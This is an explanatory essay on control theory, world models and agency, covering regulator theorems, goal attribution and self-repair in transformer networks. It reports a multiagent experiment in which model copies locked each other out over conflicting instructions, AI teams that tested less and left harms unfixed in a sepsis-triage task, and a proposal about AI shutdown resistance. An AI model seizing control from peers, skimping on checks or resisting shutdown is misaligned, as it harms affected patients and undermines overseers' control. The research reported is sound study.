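John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) points out that a best regulator only has to behave *as if* it had worked out the state of the system before responding. Wentworth then looks for conditions under which it would have to store a model. Information must arrive in two batches, and the regulator must store what it needs from the first batch, and no more, until the second arrives. The second batch must determine which of many decision problems the regulator faces, and the regulator must choose the best action in each.

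Suppose, for example, that the umbrella is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is above 50%. The walker reads a forecast in the evening, writes a note, and remembers nothing else in the morning. If the umbrella is the only decision, the walker can write the same note, "take it", whether the forecast is 60% or 90%.

But suppose the walker may also have to decide in the morning whether to call off a picnic, and should do so only if the chance of rain is above 80%. The note now has to distinguish a 60% chance from a 90% chance. If there are enough possible decisions, every difference in the chance of rain matters to at least one of them, so the shortest adequate note has to record the chance itself. Wentworth proves in general that the stored information must correspond exactly to the probabilities of the system's states, given the first batch.

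This is a much better sense of "model", but the conditions are hard to meet. A walker with a large enough notebook could copy out the whole forecast and interpret it in the morning, and one content with fairly good decisions could round the numbers. An ordinary thermostat doesn't come close to meeting the conditions, because it keeps nothing from earlier readings and always faces the same decision.

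### The internal model principle

In 1976, Francis and Wonham published the internal model principle, an engineering theorem about feedback loops. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, states it informally: a good controller contains a model of whatever generates the signals it has to track and the disturbances it has to cancel. "Good" here means that the error settles at exactly zero. The theorem also assumes that outside events can influence the controller only through the error.

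Once the error is zero, the controller receives no more information from outside, but it must still cancel the continuing disturbance. To produce the right action by itself, it needs an internal process that changes in the same way as the disturbance.

For an integral controller, that process is very simple. While the error is zero, its output stays constant, so it can perfectly cancel a disturbance that also stays constant. Suppose its output changes by 1 degree per hour for each degree of error. It then deals with three kinds of weather as follows:

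| Change in the unheated room | Lasting error | What would remove the error |
|---|---|---|
| Drops by 5 degrees and stays there | None | Nothing more is needed |
| Gets 0.5 degrees colder every hour | 0.5 degrees | A second integrator |
| Swings 5 degrees either way every day | Swings of 1.3 degrees either way | An oscillator with a 24-hour period |

An integrator models the weather only in the sense that it works on the rule that the weather stays the same. The oscillator is a more interesting model, and an experimenter could detect it from outside by freezing the thermometer's reading at exactly 20 °C. A proportional heater would then shut off. A heater with an integrator would hold its present output, and one that also had the oscillator would keep raising and lowering its output on a daily cycle.

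A device can also cancel a disturbance perfectly by measuring it directly. For example, a heater with an outdoor sensor could add exactly the heat needed to keep a room at 20 °C. But if the heater lost a tenth of its strength, a room that would be at 0 °C without heating would reach only 18 °C. An integral controller would raise its output until the room was back at 20 °C. Wonham therefore states a stronger version of the principle, in which perfect control that survives such changes requires both feedback from the error and an internal model.

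The principle doesn't apply to proportional thermostats, which always leave some error. It also gives no reason to think that the body models the weather, since Mitchell, Maloney and colleagues found no evidence of integral control of body temperature in any animal. Where the principle does apply, the controller contains a model of the disturbance. That model need not include the effects of the controller's own actions, so it isn't enough to make the controller a planner.

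Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* that an observer can describe such a model as a set of beliefs, but only beliefs of a very limited kind, which change over time and never depend on what the controller observes. A sailor who relied on a tide table and never looked at the sea would have beliefs like these.

### Competence at many goals

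In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) use a definition of a world model that is much closer to what a planner needs. Their world model gives the probability that each action, in each state, leads to each possible next state. They prove that anyone can calculate such a model from the behaviour of a sufficiently capable agent, however it was built or trained.

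An observer can estimate probabilities in an agent's environment by offering the agent choices between two goals. Suppose a mouse on ice ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75, and it will try to go right 100 times, starting from the middle each time. Its first move commits it either to ending up on the right at most *r* times or to ending up there more than *r* times. It should choose "more" if *r* is 50 and "at most" if *r* is 90. A perfect mouse switches when *r* reaches 75, so an observer who knew nothing about the ice could infer that the probability is about 0.75.

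A less competent mouse may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate less accurate. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent's chance of achieving any goal with up to *n* steps, or sub-goals, is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If *P* is the true probability, the error in the estimate is then at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For the mouse's 0.75, the formula gives these maximum errors:

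| Failure rate δ | Goals of up to 11 steps | Up to 101 steps | Up to 1,001 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

An agent that achieves 1,001-step goals only a tenth as often as it could must still have the probability right to within 0.06. But for an event that happens one time in a thousand, even a perfect agent with goals of up to 101 steps could be wrong by 0.0045, more than four times the true probability.

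Agents that pursue only immediate results need no such model. To have the best chance of being on the right after one move, the mouse only has to know that choosing right works better than choosing left, not whether it works 51% or 99% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent of this kind can reveal nothing about the probabilities.

The main theorem assumes a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and probabilities that never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and does not act at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the last two assumptions and shows that the result also holds for less general agents.

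Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals no matter how much training they had, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem shows that the information is in the policy, but Richens and colleagues say it doesn't show whether the agent uses that information to plan. A table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would meet the theorem's conditions without predicting anything. For long goals, such a table would be far too big to build, so a compact model is a more plausible explanation of a real system's success. The theorem doesn't include this argument about size.

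### Why a thermostat can do without

A thermostat has one goal at a time, so nobody can offer it choices between goals. Turning the dial changes the goal, but nobody could work out the strength of the heater from the thermostat's policy, even by trying every setting. Suppose the heater warms the room by 1 °C an hour in one house and by 3 °C an hour in another. The rule "heat when the room is below the setting" works in both houses at every setting, so the policy is the same in both.

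Now suppose the goal is to bring a room from 14 °C to 20 °C by seven in the morning without turning the heater on earlier than necessary. The heater should start at one o'clock in the first house and at five in the second, so we can infer its strength from the starting time. Behaviour under a single goal can therefore reveal a fact about the world if the best behaviour depends on that fact. Recovering a whole model takes many goals because the model contains many facts.

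Even then, the knowledge may belong to the person who set the device rather than to the device itself. If an electrician measured the heater and set a time switch to five o'clock, an observer could infer the heater's strength from the switch's behaviour in the same way.

Feedback is useful largely because it works without a model of the world. A device that can't measure a room's temperature would have to predict how the room responds in order to keep it at 20 °C in all weather. A device with a thermometer can use feedback instead, so its success is weak evidence that it has a model.

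### Reading a system's states as beliefs

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from a system's internal states rather than how well it performs. (A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters.) An observer who knows how these states change assigns each one a belief, which consists of probabilities for the things the system can't see. The assignment is consistent if, whenever an input changes the state, Bayes' rule gives the new belief from the old belief and that input. The observer also assigns the system a goal. The system together with this interpretation counts as an agent if its actions are the best for that goal, given the beliefs.

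Suppose a device is looking for cheese that is either on its left or on its right. It has a counter that starts at zero, goes up by one when the device detects a smell from the right, and goes down by one when the smell comes from the left. An observer could read the count as a belief in more than one way:

| Count | Chance that the cheese is on the right, if smells are correct 80% of the time | The same, if smells are correct 60% of the time |
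|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Both readings follow Bayes' rule at every step. If the device reaches right when the count is positive and left when it is negative, it also acts optimally under both. Nothing in the device determines whether a count of 2 means 94% or 69%. Biehl and Virgo require only that the beliefs be consistent, not true, so the device would still qualify if the smells were usually wrong.

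The requirement does rule out some readings. If the counter couldn't go above 2, another smell from the right at a count of 2 would leave the count unchanged, but on the first reading the chance should rise from 94% to 98%. Both readings in the table would then fail. Biehl and Virgo acknowledge that their definition excludes approximate updating, which is a serious restriction for real devices with limited memory.

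Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) later proved a more permissive theorem in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They treated a belief as a set of possibilities without probabilities, and allowed the system to forget. They showed that if a system can keep itself and its surroundings within some desired range indefinitely, an observer can interpret it as having consistent beliefs about its surroundings, including the belief that its goal is met.

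For example, suppose a room warms by 1 °C a minute when its heater is on and cools by 1 °C a minute when it is off. A switch turns the heater on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C. Once this is running, the room is at 19 or 20 °C whenever the switch is on, and at 20 or 21 °C whenever it is off. An observer can therefore read "on" as the belief that the room is at 19 or 20 °C. If the heater has been on for a minute and the room hasn't reached 21 °C, the room must be at 20 °C, but the switch has no separate state for that temperature. The theorem allows for this by letting the system forget.

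Virgo and colleagues admit that the beliefs may be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one unchanging belief to it, whereas a detective's beliefs change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues would like a way to separate the trivial parts of such interpretations from the rest, but they don't offer one. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they don't conclude that engineers have to start by building a model.

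The converse of the theorem also holds, so any system with beliefs of this kind about its real surroundings can regulate them. An observer who already knows that a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 21 °C therefore learns nothing more about what it can do by saying that it "believes" the room is in that range.

### Which kind of success is evidence of a model?

Keeping a variable steady isn't good evidence that a system has a model, in any sense of "model" that distinguishes a thermostat from a doorstop. If a controller responds only to the error and removes it completely, that is evidence that the controller contains a copy of the disturbance's pattern. Evidence that a system contains information about the effects of its actions has to come from tasks in which the best behaviour depends on those effects. Long, varied goals are the best source of such tasks.

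Coping with changes in the environment can be evidence of even more knowledge. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier result by two of them that an agent able to adapt to enough such changes must have learned a causal model. They argue that adapting in this way takes more knowledge than achieving many goals in an unchanging environment. Suppose a lamp and a heater always come on together. A system can plan in that room knowing only this. But if someone removes the bulb, the system also needs to know whether the light triggered the heater in order to predict whether the heater will still come on.

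## Does the goal belong to the parts, the whole or neither?

Someone must decide what counts as the system before anything can have a goal or a model of the world. The decision seems obvious for a rat or a chess program, but less so for a body whose shivering and sweating loops keep it near 37 °C although neither loop stores that figure. An observer could attribute a goal to each loop, a single goal to the body, or both.

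### Why prediction can't settle it

Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) measures how much better than chance a utility function predicts behaviour. It can't choose between these descriptions when the ends don't affect each other, because both always get the same score. A single utility function then predicts the behaviour no better than two separate ones, even if one agent is really at work.

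Suppose a thermostat chooses action *a* in situation *s*, and a float valve chooses action *b* in situation *t*. The thermostat's utility function is *U*₁ and the valve's is *U*₂, and neither device affects the other's variable. An observer decides to treat the pair as one agent that maximises *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂, with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ that can take any value. MEG's model of behaviour then makes the probability of the two actions proportional to

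exp(β(*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂)) = exp(β*w*₁*U*₁) × exp(β*w*₂*U*₂)

One factor depends only on what the thermostat does and the other only on what the valve does, so the prediction for the pair is the product of two separate predictions:

π(*a*, *b* | *s*, *t*) = π₁(*a* | *s*) × π₂(*b* | *t*)

The logarithm of a product is a sum. Random guessing splits up in the same way, because with *n* actions for one device and *m* for the other its log probability is ln(1/*n*) + ln(1/*m*). The pair's score is therefore the highest possible average of

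[ln π₁ − ln(1/*n*)] + [ln π₂ − ln(1/*m*)]

Rescaling a utility function amounts to rescaling β, as MacDermott and colleagues prove, so β*w*₁ works as the thermostat's own β and β*w*₂ as the valve's. Since the observer can choose both weights freely, each bracket can reach its own maximum, and

MEG of the pair = MEG of the thermostat + MEG of the valve

If the thermostat has a sticky switch and acts correctly 80% of the time, it scores 0.193. A valve that never makes a mistake scores 0.693, so the pair scores 0.886. The pair only approaches this figure as the valve's weight grows without limit, but with β at 1, weights of 0.69 for the thermostat and 3 for the valve give 0.883.

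A caretaker who worked the heater and the tap by hand, and was careless only about the heater, would get the same score. So would a thermostat in Oslo paired with a float valve in Lima. The weights here measure only how reliable each device is, when they should measure how much warmth the agent would give up for water. An observer who insisted on equal weights would get at most 0.74 for either the pair or the caretaker.

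The causal test of Kenton and colleagues has the opposite problem, since it would divide one person, the caretaker, into two agents. The test groups decisions with the utilities they respond to, and the caretaker has no reason to work the tap differently when the heater's effects change.

To tell whether a system is one agent or two separate control loops, an experimenter has to make the two goals interact. The experimenter may be able to do this by disabling one part, making the parts share a scarce resource, or giving them incompatible reference values.

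### Disabling one part

When one part of a system stops working, the others often behave differently, even though their goals may not have changed. Suppose two proportional heaters, each with a gain of 5 and a setting of 20 °C, warm a room that would otherwise be at 0 °C. Together they bring it to 18.2 °C, each adding 9.1 degrees. If one breaks, the room cools to 16.7 °C and the other heater adds 16.7 degrees, nearly twice as much as before. It still adds 5 degrees for each degree the room is below 20 °C, although it appears to have taken over the broken heater's role. An experimenter could confirm that this rule is unchanged by varying the outdoor temperature and measuring the heater's output at several room temperatures.

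A caretaker who keeps a house's cistern full can change aims. If the heating fails on a freezing night, the caretaker may leave a tap running so the pipes don't freeze, even though the cistern is full. A float valve doing the same job would stay shut. Rats with damage to the dorsomedial hypothalamus were more like the house with the valve, since they lost their autonomic defence against cold but kept their defence against heat.

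Neither result is conclusive. A plumber could connect a frost sensor to the tap, and the tap would then run on freezing nights without anything weighing one goal against another. One such response shows a connection, but many different responses, suited to failures that no designer had prepared for, would be much better evidence of a unified agent. A lack of response doesn't rule out a unified agent either. A person whose radio breaks will go on watering the plants as before, because the broken radio gives them no reason to change.

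### Sharing a scarce resource

A single set of preferences implies consistent rates of exchange. Suppose the caretaker's electricity runs short, and they would be equally content to lose 1 degree of warmth or 10 litres of hot water, and equally content to lose 10 litres of hot water or 2 hours of light. Then, from the same level of comfort, they should be equally content to lose 1 degree of warmth or 2 hours of light. If they would give up 4 hours of light to save that degree, no single set of preferences fits all three trade-offs.

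Separate devices on one generator have no such rates. If the heater and the boiler each need 2 kW and the generator supplies only 3 kW, whichever switches on first may keep the power. An observer trying to infer the house's trade-off between warmth and hot water would get an answer that depended on which device switched on first. An electrician could give the house a consistent, though very crude, ranking by fitting a relay that always gave the heater priority.

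The body has a conflict of this kind because sweating uses water. Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, reports that dehydration can reduce sweating, and that the body may restrict blood flow to the skin to maintain blood pressure. Either change lets the body settle at a higher temperature. The article is a commentary and doesn't quantify the effect, but it describes a link between temperature and water that two fully separate loops wouldn't have.

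Whether the link amounts to weighing one goal against the other depends on what else changes it. The example body from earlier sweats above 37.2 °C. In air at 42 °C, raising that threshold by 1 degree raises the body's temperature from 37.7 °C to 38.6 °C. Sweating must then remove 133 W of heat instead of 143 W, because a hotter body takes in less heat from the air. Each extra degree of body temperature reduces the evaporative cooling needed by 10 W, which saves about 15 millilitres of water an hour.

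Suppose a wind doubled the passive exchange of heat with the air to 20 W per degree and changed nothing else. Each extra degree of body temperature would then save about 30 millilitres of sweat an hour. A body that weighed heat against water should let its temperature rise further when the saving is larger, even if it was no more dehydrated than before. A nerve that raised the sweating threshold as the blood lost water would raise it by the same amount with or without the wind. An experiment like this could distinguish weighing from a fixed connection.

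Marino's account of humid heat counts somewhat against the idea that sweating reflects a weighing of water loss against cooling. A person resting in still, humid air may sweat heavily and get little cooling, since sweat that drips off removes water but hardly any heat. Losing more water for each degree of cooling can be sensible when someone badly needs to cool down, but it is harder to defend when the lost water provides almost no cooling. A dehydrated person can still move to the shade and have a drink, so the weighing that the sweat glands lack may happen in the person's deliberate behaviour.

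Species also differ in how they trade off cooling against saving water. When they run, elands sweat profusely and warm up only slightly, while the rectal temperature of Thomson's gazelles rises by more than 4 °C. If evolution set these trade-offs, then the goal of balancing the two needs belongs to the evolutionary process, and the animal may only carry out the result.

A team of AI agents can make very different trade-offs from those its members would make alone. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), language models built a program that decides which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. No program could both catch 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient, so the models had to choose between lives and money. The share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points higher for programs built by a single copy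 of Anthropic's Mythos Preview than for those built by a team of nine copies. For two weaker models, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. Teams tested the finished program less often and were less likely to fix harms they found, which statistically accounts for 84% of the average gap. In *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026), each agent served a different user. When four agents' software fixes competed for testing time before a deadline, teams completed the more valuable fix first in 19–49% of pairs. A random order would have given 50%, and a single agent serving all four users managed 97–100%. When the agents in a team knew the right order, they did about as well as the single agent or better, so the teams could follow a shared ranking but didn't have one.

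### Giving the parts incompatible reference values

Conflict is easiest to see in loops with integral control, which keep changing their output until their own error is zero. Suppose an incubator stands in a room at 27 °C. Its heater has a reference value of 37.2 °C and its cooler one of 36.8 °C. Each changes its contribution by 1 degree per hour for every degree of error. With *h* for the degrees that the heater adds, *c* for the degrees that the cooler removes and *T* for the temperature,

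*T* = 27 + *h* − *c*

rate of change of *h* = 37.2 − *T*

rate of change of *c* = *T* − 36.8

Subtracting the last line from the one above it gives

rate of change of *T* = 2(37.0 − *T*)

The temperature therefore moves to 37.0 °C and stays there. At that point the incubator is 0.2 degrees too cold for the heater and 0.2 degrees too warm for the cooler, so both outputs rise by 0.2 degrees an hour and cancel. If each machine can contribute at most 25 degrees, this happens:

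| Hours at 37.0 °C | Heater adds | Cooler removes | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 37.0 °C |
| 25 | 15.0 | 5.0 | 37.0 °C |
| 50 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 37.0 °C |
| 75 | 25.0 (its limit) | 15.0 | 37.0 °C |
| Some hours later | 25.0 | 15.2 | 36.8 °C |

For three days the incubator would pass the Test for the Controlled Variable almost perfectly, with an apparent reference value of 37.0 °C that neither machine stores. Then the heater reaches its maximum power, and the temperature falls to the cooler's reference value. In a room warmer than 37 °C, the cooler would reach its limit first and the temperature would settle at 37.2 °C. The proportional loops with overlapping thresholds, which caused shivering and sweating at the same time, wasted a fixed amount of energy. Integral loops waste more and more until one of them reaches its limit.

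Swapping the two settings ends the conflict. With the heater set to 36.8 °C and the cooler to 37.2 °C, both outputs fall while the temperature is between those settings, and at most one machine has to run.

A unified agent controlling both a heater and an air conditioner would choose one temperature and turn off the machine it didn't need. If both machines keep increasing their output to counteract each other, that is strong evidence that nothing is weighing one target temperature against the other. The absence of this pattern is much weaker evidence of a unified agent, because the two settings may happen to be compatible, or a simple link between the machines may keep them from running at the same time.

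Blood sugar seems to have two opposed controllers that coexist. The hormone glucagon raises it and insulin lowers it. Saunders, Koeslag and Wessels (1998), in *Integral rein control in physiology*, propose that the body usually produces both and controls blood sugar by altering the balance between them, as a rider steers with two reins. In their model, this leaves no lasting deviation from the set point. The set point comes from the relation between the rates at which the body produces the two hormones, and isn't stored anywhere. Similarly, the incubator's 37.0 °C is the temperature at which the two outputs grow equally fast. In the pancreas, however, the hormones are not independent. For example, insulin suppresses the cells that make glucagon, which helps keep both hormones from rising together.

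The model also complicates the test of disabling one part. Saunders and colleagues predict that losing insulin will shift the set point as well as weaken control, and they use this to explain why people with untreated type 1 diabetes have high blood sugar even when they take in little glucose. Similarly, removing the incubator's cooler raises the temperature at which it settles from 37.0 °C to 37.2 °C, although the heater's reference value was 37.2 °C all along. The whole system can settle at a new value while the reference values of its remaining parts stay the same, so an experimenter has to measure both.

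Language models can resolve a conflict in more ways than a heater can. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment with three copies of the same model, each told to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. With the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most of the 120 runs either ended when one copy locked the others out or never settled. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, sometimes after one copy had already won by force. In many of the truces, the copies recognised that their instructions conflicted and asked a human to intervene. Two integral controllers can't do this, because neither has any information about the other's reference value. The three copies came into conflict despite having identical weights, so sharing a trained network doesn't make several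 running copies one agent.

### Subagents that can veto each other

The heater and the cooler each act on the temperature whatever the other does. A group whose members can all veto a change behaves quite differently. Wentworth once argued that such a group can be stable without having any single utility function. *Why Not Subagents?*, which Wentworth later wrote with a co-author, illustrates the idea with two people who share a pizza and value the toppings like this:

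| Person | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

John and David swap their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. If they have mushroom, they accept pepperoni, but John vetoes anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes both mushroom and pepperoni. The pair therefore has no preference between anchovy and either of the other two. A utility function could represent this only by giving all three toppings the same value, but both prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

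If two people accept only swaps that make both of them better off, nobody can exploit them by leading them through a circle of trades. Wentworth thought that financial markets worked this way, with each trader refusing any deal that leaves them worse off. On this view, a system could be sensible and still have no overall goal beyond what its members can agree on.

*Why Not Subagents?* withdraws that conclusion because the two people can do better with a contract. Suppose John sometimes allows a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David sometimes allows one from anchovy to pepperoni. They choose the probabilities so that each kind of swap affects 10 meals in every 100. The number of anchovy pizzas stays the same, and 10 mushroom pizzas are replaced by pepperoni, which both men value 1 point more than mushroom. The members have a reason to sign further contracts until no such gains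 remain, at which point the group acts as if it maximised one utility function.

The argument requires that the members can bind themselves, and that they agree well enough about which offers are coming to find probabilities that suit them both. These conditions are often missing. *Why Not Subagents?* points out that most economists think real markets have no single "representative agent", and asks why nobody has got rich by arranging the missing contracts. One plausible answer is that arranging them costs more than it brings in. Contracts also give a group a common ranking but not common information, so the group may still not be a unified agent.

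Control loops can't make contracts with each other, but *Why Not Subagents?* mentions that designers, evolution or the training of AI systems can build in the same trade-offs. The way dehydration reduces sweating may be one such trade-off, between controlling temperature and conserving water. This matters for AI because Elliot Thornley has proposed using gaps in a system's preferences to keep it from resisting shutdown. If training tends to close those gaps, the safeguard could disappear.

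### Where to draw the boundary

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that a system has or lacks agency only relative to a frame chosen by an observer. The frame includes a boundary between the system and its surroundings, a set of causal variables, and standards for what counts as a meaningful goal and as adapting. The paper uses Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which may be part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing. In a learning program built on a neural network, the boundary could enclose the whole network and the random number generator it uses, or only the last few layers, and this choice can change even which policy is best.

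How we describe the incubator's goal depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If we draw it around the heater, the system has a reference value of 37.2 °C and the cooler is a disturbance. If we draw it around the cooler instead, the heater is the disturbance and the reference value is 36.8 °C. With both machines inside the boundary, the system holds 37.0 °C. All three descriptions are correct.

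Abel and colleagues go further and call the choice of frame arbitrary. They argue for this philosophically and say that a formal proof is still to come. "Arbitrary" seems too strong for the choice of boundary. Treating the thermostat in Oslo and the valve in Lima as one system adds nothing to describing them separately. But a description of the incubator's machines as one system is more informative, because 37.0 °C appears only when they act on the same air. And if an experimenter showed that another part weighed warmth against electricity and adjusted both dials accordingly, a boundary that excluded that part would leave the settings unexplained.

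In the incubator as it stands, each part has a reference value and the whole has a balance point, but nothing in it ranks temperatures all things considered. This matters to anyone who wants to change its behavior, because a technician who knew only that the incubator "aims at 37.0 °C" could not tell which dial to turn to raise the temperature to 37.1 °C. Turning the heater up to 37.4 °C would work, but the two outputs would then climb by 0.3 degrees an hour. Turning the cooler up to 37.0 °C would produce the same temperature and slow the climb to 0.1 degrees an hour.

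## Do trained neural networks contain control loops?

Researchers can read or change any number in a neural network, but the numbers have no labels, so a control loop is harder to identify than the two dials in the incubator. Some of what researchers find looks like regulation. When they disable one part of a language model, other parts often make up for some of the loss, and a model that someone has pushed off topic sometimes returns to the question. Whether a control loop is responsible depends first on how the network's parts are connected.

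### A network that runs forward only

Most language models are transformers. They work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads a running total called the residual stream and adds its output to it. A layer usually consists of attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block of neurons called an MLP, which works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model gives each possible next token a score, or logit, and converts the scores into probabilities.

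Within one forward pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Layer 20 can read what layer 18 added and cancel some of it, but it can't affect what layer 18 computes. Nor does any layer receive the effects of its own output as input.

This makes it more like the heater with an outdoor sensor than like a thermostat. If damage weakens the later layer, that layer compensates for less, because it never receives the remaining error and so doesn't increase its response.

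Strictly speaking, a system has feedback only if its output returns as input. A recurrent network feeds its own state back in at every step, and an AI agent that runs a command receives the result. An ordinary language model gets feedback when it generates text, because it adds each new token to its input before running again. From earlier tokens, each attention layer receives only what the layers below it produced, so upper layers can influence lower ones only through the generated token. With 100,000 possible tokens, this narrow channel carries at most 17 bits per token.

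### Self-repair after damage

In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, completes sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to". Some attention heads copy the right name, Anna, and when the researchers disabled these, other heads seemed to take over. They suspected that the model had developed these backups because of dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training.

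In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, then compared the fall in the preferred answer's logit with the fall expected if nothing else changed. For layers in the middle of the network, changes in later layers offset about 70% of the expected fall. In one example, disabling the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more to the answer.

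Some of the compensation came from reduced suppression rather than from one part taking over from another. MLPs in the late layers tend to push down the leading answer, and they did so less when the layer that promoted it was removed. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost contribution explained 92% of the variance in the compensation, almost all of which came from MLPs suppressing the answer less. McGrath and colleagues describe this as a negative-feedback effect, but the MLPs' output never returns to the layer they compensate for.

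In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied single heads on ordinary text, where earlier work had studied whole layers on factual prompts. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's own contribution. If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but disabling it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The results varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. Sometimes the rest of the model did not compensate at all, and sometimes the logit ended up higher than before the head was disabled.

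Some of the repair comes from normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's overall size. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division scales up everything that remains. If the right token's logit is 15, scaling it up by 2% adds 0.3, enough to account for all the repair in the example. In Pythia-160M, a small research model, heads in the last attention layer have nothing after them except this normalisation, and disabling them can still do less damage than expected. Rushing and Nanda's rough estimate is that normalisation accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair.

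Four quite different mechanisms can therefore make a network look as if it regulates its answer:

| Mechanism | What happens after the damage | Experiment that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Everything that remains counts for more | Freeze the scaling factor |
| Weaker opposition | A part that worked against the lost one does less | Weaken the lost part's signal in steps |
| Backup | Another part does the lost part's job | Disable the backup as well |
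| Feedback | The output shows an error, and the system acts on it | Falsify the output that returns |

### Backups and counterweights

Callum McDougall and colleagues described a clear case of weaker opposition in 2023. One attention head in GPT-2 Small lowers the logit of whatever token the model is currently predicting if that token has already appeared in the text, a behaviour called copy suppression. Suppose other heads raise a token's logit by 1.0 and the suppressing head lowers it by 0.7, for a net gain of 0.3. Disabling the other heads leaves nothing to suppress, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. An experimenter would record 0.7 of self-repair even though nothing had replaced the disabled heads.

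Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They weakened and then reversed the signal from these neurons in steps, and measured how the contributions of 81 units further up changed. Of these units, 52 were "counterweights" that responded against the signal, 16 passed it on, and 13 showed no reliable response.

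The steps matter because removing a signal completely can't distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on in an emergency. With illustrative numbers, their contributions to the verdict might be:

| Signal remaining | Counterweight | Emergency backup |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| 50% | −0.6 | 0.0 |
| 0% | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Both contribute 0.8 more once the signal is gone, but only the counterweight's contribution has changed when the signal is half gone. The real units behaved like counterweights. A straight line fitted at three signal strengths predicted their contributions at other strengths with an *R*² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the change. This doesn't necessarily contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because changing one neuron's signal may barely shrink the residual stream.

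Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair isn't a reaction to damage, because the same fixed coefficient is at work in the undamaged model. But a fixed coefficient doesn't rule out control, since a thermostat's gain is also fixed before the weather changes. A better reason not to call the counterweights regulators is that they counteract correct signals too, whereas a thermostat counteracts the weather but responds to its dial. When a true statement replaces a false one, the signal from the main neurons reverses, as it should, and the counterweights reduce the effect of that change.

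Other work suggests that backups also exist. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates weaker copy suppression from the response of the rest of the network. When the researchers disabled ten heads that retrieve information from earlier text in GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network supplied 0.51 of the 0.97 logits of total repair. With twenty or more heads disabled, it contributed at least twice as much as weaker suppression did. However, "the rest of the network" covers everything outside two groups of heads, so it could include many of Ahmad and colleagues' counterweights.

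A backup is also hard to find by disabling heads one at a time. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tried to identify eight known backup heads in GPT-2 Small. When it ranked heads by the effect of disabling each one in the intact model, a backup outranked another head 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When it ranked them by how much that effect grew after the three main name-copying heads were removed, a backup outranked another head 94% of the time. Counterweights could also rise in this second ranking, and Ahmad and colleagues found that all seven heads that fitted their straight-line rule on this task were counterweights.

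### Layers that undo each other's work

This kind of opposition is common even in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions in which different layers change the residual stream. On a scale where −1 means exactly opposite and 0 means unrelated, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 in five of seven model families, while layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%.

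When Patrawala and colleagues doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer's output often pointed partly in the missing direction. This resembles a controller, which pushes a quantity down when it is above a reference value and up when it is below. But the point where the response crosses zero isn't by itself evidence of a reference value, because the response was roughly a straight line, and any sloping line crosses zero somewhere.

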